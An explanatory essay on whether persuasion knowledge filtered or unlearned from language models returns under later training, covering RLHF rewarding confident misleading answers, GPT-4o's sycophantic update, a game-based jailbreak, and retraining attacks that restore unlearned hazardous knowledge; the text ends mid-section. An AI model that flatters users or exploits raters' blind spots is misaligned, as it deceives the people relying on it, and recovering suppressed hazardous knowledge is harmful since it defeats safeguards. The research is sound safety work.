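# Whether persuasion knowledge removed from a language model returns under further training

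## The proposal to remove persuasion knowledge, and why later training matters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text. Much of that text is about how people reason, where their judgment goes wrong, and what gets them to buy something or change their minds. Persuasion knowledge is what a model has learned about how influence changes people's beliefs and choices, including the systematic errors people make in judgment. A model can use this knowledge to help a nurse explain a vaccine to a worried parent. The same knowledge can be used to manipulate people, which means influencing them by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. Some people therefore propose removing it to make models less manipulative.

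In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (Noema magazine, 2025), the law professor Martin Skladany asks lawmakers to bar companies from training AI models on behavioral economics and neuroscience. The banned topics would include framing effects (people choose differently when the same options are worded differently), loss aversion (people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain), anchoring (people's estimates shift towards the first number they see), present bias (people prefer a small reward now to a larger one later), the endowment effect (people overvalue what they already own), choice overload, herd behavior and social normalization. The ban would also cover neuroscience research on how regions of the brain interact, and on how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions. Skladany would allow exceptions for some medical and public health research, and for specialized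 educational tools with no connection to the internet or to other AI programs.

Skladany calls such bans "datarails", by analogy with guardrails, the limits that companies place on a model's output. Guardrails leave the knowledge in the model, so they have to catch every bad use of it, and users keep finding ways around them. One hacker got bomb-making instructions out of ChatGPT by proposing a game. Manipulation is even harder to catch at the output, because slanted answers scattered among many accurate ones don't look harmful. Checking the training text beforehand seems simpler. To enforce the ban, companies would document what they had excluded and disclose a random sample of their data, while government testers and hackers working for bounties would try to extract forbidden material from the finished model.

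Skladany expects companies to object that they can't make an existing model unlearn all this, and calls the objection a "smoke screen" because retraining is expensive but possible. Researchers have since tested that claim on other kinds of knowledge. Skladany also concedes that a model that had never read any neuroscience might still work out the same weaknesses from the way people communicate with each other, but replies that a future possibility doesn't excuse companies from acting now. That is fair as a point about policy. But the concession may apply more widely than Skladany suggests, because companies also train models on how people react to the models' own answers.

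### How developers build a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the several rounds of training that go into building a model. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples from this text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, whenever its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. The model learns about behavioral economics at this stage, from text that also includes novels, advertisements and arguments between strangers. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) lists manipulation among the dangerous skills that language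 models can acquire in pretraining.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. A developer might fine-tune the base model on thousands of good answers to questions, or a hospital might fine-tune it on radiology reports.

Approval training rewards a model for responses that people rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid evaluators, or ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button, rate a sample of the model's responses. Having people rate every response would cost too much, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. The main model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

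Training continues after a model is released to the public, so anyone who removes something from a model has to account for the later training too. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly a year after launch, each with new post-training (all training that follows pretraining).

### Filtering, unlearning and relearning

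Skladany's proposed ban is a form of filtering, which means removing text on a topic from the training data before the model learns from it. A company that has already trained its model would have to restart pretraining to comply fully.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or behavior. The developer specifies a forget set, the examples whose effect should be removed, and usually a retain set, the examples whose effect should stay. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), unlearning succeeds if the model behaves like one trained from scratch on the same data without the forget set. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that some methods aim to remove the knowledge inside the model, while others control the model's behavior and leave its internal traces of the knowledge in place. A tester who only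 asks the model questions may find no difference between the two.

Further training can show whether knowledge was removed from a model or only hidden. Relearning is the return of removed knowledge or behavior through later training. It can be measured by the number of training steps, examples or tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) needed to restore an ability to a stated level. Yoon and colleagues use the term benign relearning for cases where the later data contain none of the content that comes back. A model that had never seen the forget set could not recover it from unrelated text, so if a forgotten passage reappears after training on something else, the passage was still in the weights.

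These definitions fit a list of facts better than they fit persuasion. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) points out that unlearning usually targets what a model knows, whereas deception is a behavior that depends on context. It therefore matters whether the thing to remove is a fact, a skill or a disposition (a tendency to behave in a certain way).

### What happens when a rater cannot check

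Suppose a user asks whether a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls should take warfarin, a blood thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this case as an example of an answer that is hard to verify. The model writes two responses. The first explains that the drug lowers her risk of a stroke, that her kidney disease and falls raise the risk of bleeding, and that her doctor needs to weigh the two. The second says she should take it because warfarin is the standard treatment. A rater with no medical training and only three minutes to decide picks the second because it sounds more knowledgeable.

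The reward model's data show that the rater preferred a confident answer to a hedged one, but not why. After thousands of comparisons like this, the reward model gives higher scores to answers that sound certain, and the main model's answers grow more certain whether or not they grow more accurate. The main model in this example can become misleading without anyone intending it and without training on a textbook about persuasion.

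Real raters behave somewhat like this. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 of these texts, and the researchers checked 300 of them carefully. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They marked more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer. A separate group rated overall quality, and those ratings rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect). The correlation alone doesn't prove that a confident tone raises ratings, since better answers may also seem more assertive. The missed errors are stronger evidence because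 the researchers could compare the crowdworkers' error counts with their own.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. R* is the quality the developer wants, such as correctness. R-human is the rating that a person with limited time gives, and R-train is the score from a reward model that imitates such people. Training pushes up R-train. If the model raises it by giving better answers, all three rise. But R-train inherits the raters' blind spots, so the model can also raise it by exploiting them, and then R-human may rise too while R* stays the same. In the warfarin example, the confident answer scores higher on R-human and R-train but lower on R*.

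Researchers disagree about how often ordinary approval training teaches a model to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious bugs in the experiment that Wen and colleagues built on this idea, but they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

### Who brings the knowledge back

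Filtering or unlearning happens at one point in a model's development, but training continues for as long as the developer keeps improving the product. Part of that later training rewards whatever responses sway raters, so it might restore the persuasion knowledge that was removed.

There is a decent argument that persuasion knowledge wouldn't return under further training. Reinforcement strengthens responses that the model already produces occasionally. If filtering had really left a model unable to frame a price misleadingly, raters would never see it do so, and the reward model would have no such responses to score. But much of what sways people requires no theory of persuasion. Any model with a good command of English can sound certain or agree with the user, and its responses vary enough by chance that some will score better than others. That makes Skladany's concession harder to set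 aside. Approval training scores every attempt, whereas a model that learns people's weaknesses from their conversations has to pick them up indirectly.

The answer may also depend on who does the later training. An outsider might restore the knowledge on purpose by downloading a released model, or paying for a company's fine-tuning service, and retraining the model on the material that the developer took out. A routine update by the developer could also restore it by accident.

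An accident similar to the developer's happened in April 2025, though nobody had removed anything from the model involved. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Results from the standard pre-release tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The episode shows that a company's own training can accidentally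 shift a model towards pleasing people and that most of the company's checks can miss the change, but it doesn't show that approval training can rebuild knowledge a model has lost.

Researchers often don't distinguish between an outsider attacking a model and a developer training it further for ordinary reasons. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) calls retraining on loosely related public text an "attack", even though a company could easily use the same text for innocent reasons. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) defines a "benign retraining attack", in which a user with no malicious intent trains the model on unrelated data. Its "harmful" counterpart uses part of the forget set and may be intentional or not. In these labels, "benign" describes the data or the person, and "attack" describes the result. *BLUR* (2025), a set of tests for unlearning methods, makes the distinction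 more clearly, warning that ordinary modifications can undo unlearning by accident.

The evidence should be read differently for attackers and developers. An attacker picks the data most likely to work and stops once the knowledge is back. The number of training steps needed to recover the knowledge is therefore a natural measure of the defense, because fewer people will attempt an attack that takes more steps. A developer isn't trying to recover the knowledge and would probably avoid the forget set, but may train for much longer, trains again with each update, and rewards the model for winning people over. Unlike someone defending against an attacker, the developer can also test the model after every update and repeat the removal if the knowledge has come back, though this only helps if the tests can detect that knowledge.

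Most experiments test whether an outsider can restore the removed knowledge by tampering with a model's published weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on dual-use biology (research that could help to make weapons as well as medicines) out of the training data, then tampered with the weights as an outsider might. They left out formal instruction fine-tuning, the step that teaches a base model to act as a chatbot, because their tests only required answers to single questions. For Skladany's ban, the effect of the developer's own later training matters more, since a company could comply fully with the ban and then train its model on the approval of millions of users.

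Attack experiments are still somewhat informative about that case. If a few dozen training steps on harmless text bring the knowledge back, the removal is unlikely to survive a developer's next update. A removal that withstands long training on the forbidden text has passed a demanding test, but approval training may still teach the model to sway people without any text about techniques such as loss aversion.

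## Deciding what to remove: facts, skill or disposition

To comply with Skladany's ban, a company would have to decide, document by document, which training text to leave out. A journal article on loss aversion is an easy case. A car dealer's memoir is harder, and so is *Othello*, which doesn't discuss behavioral economics but shows Iago talking a man into murdering his wife.

Stephen Casper, later one of the two lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, argued in the LessWrong post *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023) that a model should know only what its intended use requires. Casper named three kinds of thing that developers might remove: facts, such as the ingredients of a weapon; skills, meaning proficiency at a procedure, such as writing certain kinds of code; and tendencies, such as being dishonest or manipulative. Casper added skills after a reader, Thomas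 Kwa, commented that GPT-4's knowledge of coding doesn't reduce to a list of facts. Casper also listed human psychology among the subjects that advanced models in high-stakes settings might do without.

Sales manuals and research on biases state facts about persuasion. The skill is the ability to persuade, which dialogue, advertising and fiction show without explaining. The disposition, which Casper calls a tendency, is the model's readiness to use the facts or the skill on someone, including a rater whose approval it is being trained to win.

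### What a filter could catch

A developer looking for concrete items to filter could start from the persuasion mechanisms that El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) map in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Their map includes flattery, fake expertise, gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality), anchoring, cherry-picking and the decoy effect, in which a third option makes one of the other two look better.

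Stated facts are the easiest of these to find. The decoy effect has a distinctive name, so a keyword list would catch most texts that explain it. "Anchoring" is harder because the word is also used of boats. O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this kind of ambiguity in biology by sending any document with at least two listed terms to a trained classifier, which assessed the meaning. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, similarly distinguishes specific facts, which keyword filters remove fairly easily, from abstract concepts, which call for a filter that is itself a model. Even a good keyword list would miss a sales manual that taught anchoring without naming it, by telling readers to open with a number far above what they hope to get.

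Text that shows persuasion without describing it is harder to filter. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, reports that language models absorb strategies of deception and concealment from their training text, along with its biases. The people who wrote that text may not have known it contained those strategies. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, found that people edited statements in ways that revealed a working model of deception they couldn't articulate when asked. Researchers can also leave out telltale words deliberately. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes datasets meant to induce behaviors such as drunk driving without using the words that would name them. One of its methods discards every example containing a listed word, so a keyword filter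 with the same list would not catch any of the remaining examples.

A trained classifier can recognize some techniques from the wording alone. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) compared a classifier's labels for propaganda techniques with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier scored 0.70 to 0.75 on loaded language and 0.45 to 0.52 on appeals to fear. It scored 0.03 to 0.37 on sowing doubt, and the researchers dropped that technique. The human annotators agreed only moderately with each other about doubt, so a better classifier might not help much.

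Cherry-picking is even harder to detect, because every sentence in a cherry-picked passage can be true and a pretraining filter normally has access only to the document. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark of information manipulation in conversations, had people check its labels using a full packet of evidence rather than the conversation clip alone.

Developers would probably have to build most of this themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one developer's pretraining filter, which removes duplicates, sexual content and personal data but leaves detection of specific harms for later. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports an audit in which existing filters let through an advertisement for cannabis gummies.

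A disposition isn't in the text the way a fact is. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* defines deception as contradicting, under pressure, a truth that the model reliably asserts in a neutral setting, so the model has the relevant fact in both cases. The nearest thing to filter might be writing about AI systems that behave badly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested both filtering out discussion of AI and adding synthetic text that portrays AI positively. Filtering added little to the effect of the synthetic text, including on the Dark Triad personality traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, the last of which is close to a disposition to manipulate).

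A developer would also need to measure the disposition separately from the skill, because filtering could make a model worse at manipulation without making it try less often. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately in experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, the UK and India. It measures propensity by looking at the manipulative process, such as the cues a model uses, and efficacy by looking at changes in what participants believe and do.

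Another problem with starting from the easy items is that they may not carry the most risk. El-Sayed and colleagues rank their mechanisms by risk of harm, though they caution that this is not an exact science. They place anchoring and framing, which are typical of Skladany's list, in a group of intermediate risk. They rank gaslighting, threats and fake expertise higher, and people can attempt these without studying behavioral economics.

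### Why knowledge and dispositions may respond differently

Two experiments on harmful text suggest that filtering can backfire. In one, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web documents from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on different selections. Each model was then trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned on math problems, which tends to erode refusals. After that, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time against a model trained on the raw data and 43.8% of the time against a model trained only on the safest documents. The researchers' explanation is that a model that never sees unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. Adding rewritten versions of the unsafe text, with its risks explained, brought the rate down to 33.6%. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests reduced it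 to 25.1%, and moral education material to 20.0%. The refusal dialogues covered fraud and deception, among other harms, so this experiment is somewhat closer to manipulation than a study of toxic language would be.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. With 10% of the text from 4chan, the base model's toxicity score on one test rose from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100, but the toxicity was then easier to suppress. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept as it generates text. Weak steering lowered the score to 36.3 for the model trained only on clean text and 16.3 for the model trained partly on 4chan. Direct preference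 optimization, which trains a model on preferences between responses, lowered the scores to 38.9 and 27.5, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered them to 39.3 and 37.6.

Li and colleagues think that a model with more examples of toxicity forms a more distinct internal representation of it, which developers can suppress without disturbing much else. The benefit peaked at around 10% 4chan text and partly reversed above that. But at the strongest setting, steering damaged general text prediction more in the model trained on 4chan text than in the clean one. Without steering, adversarial prompts succeeded about equally often against both models (80% of the time for the clean model, 82% for the other). With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the other.

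O'Brien and colleagues, whose biology filter had held up well against fine-tuning, found these results odd and suggest that the difference lies in what the filter removes. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of training documents, so a filter can keep it from a model. Toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests are dispositions, which don't require precise knowledge. A model can pick up such a disposition from almost anywhere, and may need to have seen the behavior to resist it.

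O'Brien and colleagues then attacked two of the models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, but much more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the attacker's prompt includes examples of compliance with harmful requests. That fits the hypothesis, though the comparison with the biology models is loose, because those were about four times larger and the filters and tests were different.

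Filtering does affect dispositions. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model trained without 4chan data was less toxic until the researchers intervened to control toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) also found that models generated less toxic text when such text was filtered out of their training data. At least in small models, filtering seems to weaken a bad disposition at first but make it harder to control later.

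*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on vocabulary. The researchers removed medical text from pretraining, in one version token by token, and then trained the models to refuse health questions. The models with medical tokens removed refused these questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The researchers suspect that these models were separating tokens they had trained on from tokens they hadn't. That distinction wouldn't work for toxicity, because a model trained without abusive posts has still been trained on most of the words in them.

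### Where persuasion falls

Parts of persuasion fall on both sides of the distinction that O'Brien and colleagues draw. An estimate of how far an anchor shifts people's guesses is precise knowledge, and the decoy effect is fairly specialized. Both have their own vocabulary, so under the token explanation, too, a filter should be able to remove them. Loss aversion is also precise, but it appears in business books, investment advice and newspaper columns, so it fits less clearly with a hypothesis about small subsets of documents.

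The skill doesn't fit neatly on either side. Like knowledge, it takes practice and detail, but examples of it are everywhere, as they are for toxicity. In the comments on Casper's post, aog pointed out that a model can assemble hazardous knowledge from many documents that are individually harmless. Casper had raised a similar worry about models learning bad things from text that seems benign. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* acknowledges that its classifier looks for text containing medical knowledge, even though other text can also improve a model's medical ability. This should happen more with persuasion, which is harder to recognize in text than medicine, with its Latin names and dosages.

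I think the most important question is whether manipulation needs precise knowledge. Culturing a dangerous pathogen takes knowledge of biology that general skill with words can't replace, so removing that knowledge removes the ability. But a market trader can open with a high price without having heard of anchoring. A filter could therefore succeed by its own test, leaving a model unable to answer questions about loss aversion, without making the model any worse at framing a price. None of these experiments filtered text about persuasion, so this is only a prediction from the hypothesis.

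Exemptions like Skladany's for medicine and public health could be hard to apply even when only factual knowledge is removed. The models trained without medical text could tell medicine from other subjects, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. If a model knows equally little about every form of influence, it may be hard to train it to help with a vaccination campaign but refuse to help with a deceptive sales campaign.

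### Whether ignorance makes a model easier to fool

Removing persuasion knowledge could also make a model worse at recognizing deceit, since recognizing deceit and practicing it appear to draw on much of the same knowledge. The model might then fail to warn a user about a scam, or fall for one itself. MiguelDev, another reader of Casper's post, wrote that a model taught only harmless information would become a "rabbit", unable to protect itself from predators.

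The most direct evidence for this objection comes from studies of toxicity. The filtering in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* made models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it. Li and colleagues found that models got steadily better at detecting toxicity as more text from 4chan was added to their training data.

There is some evidence from people too. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, report that better liars were better at detecting lies in a face-to-face task, apparently independently of general intelligence. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* replicated the link, though it notes two earlier studies that found none, possibly because their participants didn't interact. A correlation across people doesn't establish that removing one ability would remove the other. The replicated link may reflect something as narrow as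 response time, since liars tend to answer more slowly and good liars can hide the delay.

Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the same post, accepted part of the objection and gave the best reply to the rest. Dearnaley argued that a model should keep basic knowledge of deceit, because it helps the model avoid deceit as much as commit it. But a small proportion of information is specialized and dangerous enough to filter out, in Dearnaley's view, and a developer could supply it through retrieval, giving the model a document to read when an authorized user needs it. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar suggestion for biology, with restricted databases for trusted users. Dearnaley was less hopeful about skills. Detecting deceit and deceiving people are separate skills, but Dearnaley couldn't see how to filter training text to weaken only the second, though Dearnaley thought some unlearning methods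 might do it.

Retrieval works well when a researcher asks for the literature on anchoring. It works less well for scam detection, because the model has to detect signs of a scam before it can look up the relevant information. A filtered model can recognize a medical question by its vocabulary, but not a scam, because con artists use ordinary words.

However, the objection assumes that models with the knowledge are good at using it. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), researchers inserted manipulative claims into material that models were ranking. The models identified the claim as manipulation in about 2% of their reasoning traces (the working they write out before answering), so filtering out the knowledge could not make detection much worse there. Models may need training in when to be suspicious more than they need more text on cognitive bias.

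Dearnaley also proposed keeping the bad examples and labeling them, so that the model learns to tell good behavior from bad and the developer can ask for the good kind. MiguelDev objected that the supporting experiment used a model with only 124 million parameters. Maini and colleagues tried a related approach at a larger scale, and found that rewriting documents worked better than deleting them. For persuasion, this might mean annotating the sales manual instead of removing it, but Skladany's ban wouldn't permit keeping it.

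### Sorting six passages

Suppose a developer removes a passage only if a filter could reliably identify it and the model could either do without it or look it up. The table applies that rule to six invented passages.

| Source | Passage | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bias study | "Participants who first saw a price of $900 valued the watch at $740 on average. Those who first saw $300 valued it at $410." | Remove |
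| Fundraising script | "If she hesitates, say that most families on her street have given. Ask for $200, then settle for $50." | Remove |
| Novel | "'Nobody in that house listens to you,' he said, filling her glass. 'I do.'" | Keep |
| Negotiation transcript | "I've got another buyer coming at four. I can hold it for you until then." | Unclear |
| Public health message | "Measles can kill. Nine in ten parents in this county have vaccinated their children." | Keep |
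| Fraud warning | "The caller will say he is from your bank and that you must move your money within the hour. Hang up." | Keep |

The bias study is the best candidate for removal. It states a precise result in technical prose, and a psychologist who needs the study can supply it. The fundraising script is also fairly easy to identify because it gives instructions. If the page had only the fundraiser's spoken lines, a filter would have much less evidence to identify it by, and the decision would probably change to unclear.

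The public health message puts the same kind of social pressure on its reader as the script does. But if its figures are accurate, it also gives a parent relevant facts, which El-Sayed and colleagues count as rational persuasion. They admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body. A classifier that looked for appeals to fear could easily remove the measles message. The annotators in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* marked 76 sentences to keep as practical how-to information, and one annotator worried about losing health information that people with a particular condition need.

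The seller in the negotiation may be bluffing or may have another buyer. The transcript doesn't contain enough information to tell, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't help. The seduction scene is more clearly manipulative, since the man is isolating the woman from her family while building trust. But a filter strict enough to catch it would also remove much fiction and many of the examples that could teach a model to recognize the same behavior in a user's account of a relationship.

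A fraud warning can describe fake authority and time pressure about as clearly as a manual for fraudsters would. A topic filter might well remove it from the training data, and users would lose a warning they need. If the developer keeps it, the model learns how the scam works, so a tester should expect to find that knowledge even in a model that can't define anchoring.

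## Unlearning after pretraining, and how quickly the knowledge returns

Unlearning takes far less computation than restarting pretraining on filtered text. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025), making a small model forget 100 facts took about 15 minutes on two chips. If the facts stayed forgotten, a developer could remove persuasion knowledge from a finished model without the expensive retraining Skladany has in mind. In most experiments the facts came back, often after very little training, although one recent method has resisted this much better than the others.

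### Three ways to make a model forget

Suppose the forget set contains a question x, "What is the decoy effect?", and its correct answer y. The model gives that answer some probability, p(y | x). Ordinary training would raise this probability. Gradient ascent lowers it, by minimizing

average of log p(y | x) over the forget set.

Gradient ascent lowers the logarithm of the answer's probability, which has no lower limit. Halving the probability reduces the logarithm by the same amount whether the answer is likely or already one in a billion, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. When Singh and colleagues used gradient ascent alone, the model's accuracy on the forget set fell from 76% to 0%, but accuracy on neighboring facts that it should have kept also fell, from 60% to 0%. Developers therefore usually add a second term that trains the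 model on the retain set at the same time, a combination known as gradient difference.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. Preference training normally uses pairs of responses, one better and one worse, and NPO keeps only the worse one, which here is the answer to forget. It compares p(y | x) with p₀(y | x), the probability that the original model gave the same answer. Writing r for the ratio p / p₀, NPO minimizes

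average of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β) over the forget set,

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This quantity can't fall below zero. Its effect is to multiply each push that gradient ascent would have made by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). The multiplier is 1 at the start, when r is 1, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, the value that Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, use, it is about 0.67 once the answer is a thousand times less likely than before and 0.18 once it is ten billion times less likely. Training slows down, and the model usually survives in better condition.

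Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The developer picks one layer and a random direction u, and then minimizes

average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over forget text + α · average of ‖h(z) − h₀(z)‖² over retain text.

h stands for the activations at the chosen layer, h₀ for those of the original model, and ‖·‖² for squared distance. The first term pushes the activations for all forget text to the same meaningless point, and c sets how far. The second term keeps the activations for retain text where they were, and α sets how strongly. When someone asks about the decoy effect, the later layers receive noise, and the model can't answer.

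None of the three objectives measures what is left in the weights. Gradient ascent and NPO measure only how likely certain answers are after certain questions, so a model can score well just by becoming unlikely to begin the answer. With RMU, developers commonly change the weights in only three layers, so anything stored in later layers is still there. Dang and colleagues tested a close relative of RMU on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity. Unlearning lowered the model's score on the biology questions from 63.9% to 26.8%, about what guessing would give. They then cancelled the shift in the model's activations, with no further training, and the score rose to 62.8%.

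### Testing on facts that the retraining left out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the unlearned facts and tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first set. Retraining on the whole forget set and measuring how fast accuracy returns can't show that any facts survived unlearning, because the retraining teaches them again. But if a model has unlearned a list of birthdays and gives Ben's correctly after retraining only on Ana's, Ben's must have still been in its weights. For facts learned in pretraining, this retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning.

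Two other papers from 2024 had similarly discouraging results. Hu and colleagues made a model forget a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then trained it on general descriptions of the characters and recovered the passage. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous knowledge that RMU had suppressed. After these results, it was safest to assume that almost any fine-tuning could undo unlearning.

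The held-out test is much better at detecting hidden knowledge than at proving erasure. Any held-out facts that return during retraining were still in the model. If they don't return, they may be gone, or that particular retraining may have failed to bring them out, and a longer or different run might succeed.

### Why text on another subject can restore a fact

*BLUR* concluded that retraining text restores more when its topic is closer to the forgotten material. That makes sense for Harry Potter, but it doesn't explain results such as ten unrelated examples restoring knowledge of biology. Yoon and colleagues reran some of the *BLUR* experiments and found two problems. The sets of retraining text differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others, and *BLUR* measured recovery at a fixed point although it often peaked earlier. When they equalized the number of steps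 and used the best score from each run, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On Harry Potter trivia, dummy Latin ("Lorem ipsum") restored about as much as passages about Harry did.

They attribute this to sentence structure. They worked with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made a model forget ten of the authors. They tested whether the model could still answer questions such as what the full name is of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain day in 1956. They trained one group of models on other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born or which prizes they had won, and another group on the full-name question about authors the model had not been made to forget.

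After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first kind of text, which contains the forgotten names, brought none of them back as answers, while training on the second kind, which contains none of them, restored them within a few steps. A model that had never learned about the ten authors stayed at 0% after either kind of training, so the names can't have come from the new text.

To see why, Yoon and colleagues split each answer to a full-name question into its stock phrasing ("The full name of the author is") and the name itself. Because the full-name questions and their answers are all worded much alike, unlearning suppressed the shared phrasing more than the names, and the model failed mostly because it could no longer begin the answer. Training on the same sentence with other people's names restored the phrasing, and the model then produced the forgotten name.

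If this is right, a developer should reword the questions before unlearning so that they share no pattern to suppress. When the researchers did this, no names came back after 50 steps of unlearning, and a combined score for facts the model should have kept rose from 0.16 to 0.31.

Rewording the questions may not be enough outside TOFU, though. Singh and colleagues used five rewordings of each question for unlearning with every method they compared. With gradient difference, accuracy on the unlearned facts was 2% after unlearning but rose to 51% after the model trained on 200 general-knowledge questions about other things. Like the unlearned questions, these were short and factual with short answers, and this broader similarity may have helped restore the facts.

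### How much retraining it takes

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, measured the return of knowledge over a longer period. They used TOFU and a model with about a billion parameters, and scored the model by how much of a forgotten answer they had to supply before it completed the rest. A score of 1 means they supplied none of the answer, and a score near 0 means they supplied almost all of it. They retrained each model on the forget and retain sets together. The last column shows a comparison model that had never learned the forgotten facts.

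| Passes through the data | RMU | NPO | Pruning | Never taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 | 0.365 |

Models unlearned with each of the three methods regained most of the knowledge by the tenth pass. Some of this recovery is ordinary learning, because the retraining data included the forgotten answers. Ordinary learning alone took the comparison model, which started with none of the knowledge, to 0.365 in ten passes. The rest of the recovery reflects knowledge that unlearning had left behind. The NPO model passed 0.365 within five passes, and the RMU model within one.

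Chen and colleagues devised the pruning method, which sets to zero the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. They reasoned that fine-tuning can change a weight only if the new data activate the part of the model that feeds into it, so later training on ordinary text should not change the deleted weights. Pruning did slow the return of the knowledge, but it also made the model less useful in general. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pruned model's general usefulness was 0.41, against 0.59 for the model that had never learned the facts.

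They also retrained models on the retain set alone, which is closer to what a developer would do and can't teach the forgotten answers. Averaged over forget sets of three sizes, one pass raised the RMU model's score from 0.105 to 0.412, while the comparison model didn't improve.

### When a damaged model looks like a successful removal

A low score after retraining isn't always a good sign. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied a range of unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter model to remove the knowledge that WMDP tests, then gave 11 of the resulting models the same amount of retraining. The RMU model regained 27.4 percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions, while the gradient ascent model and two others regained at most 1.2 points. On this measure, gradient ascent would look like one of the best methods available.

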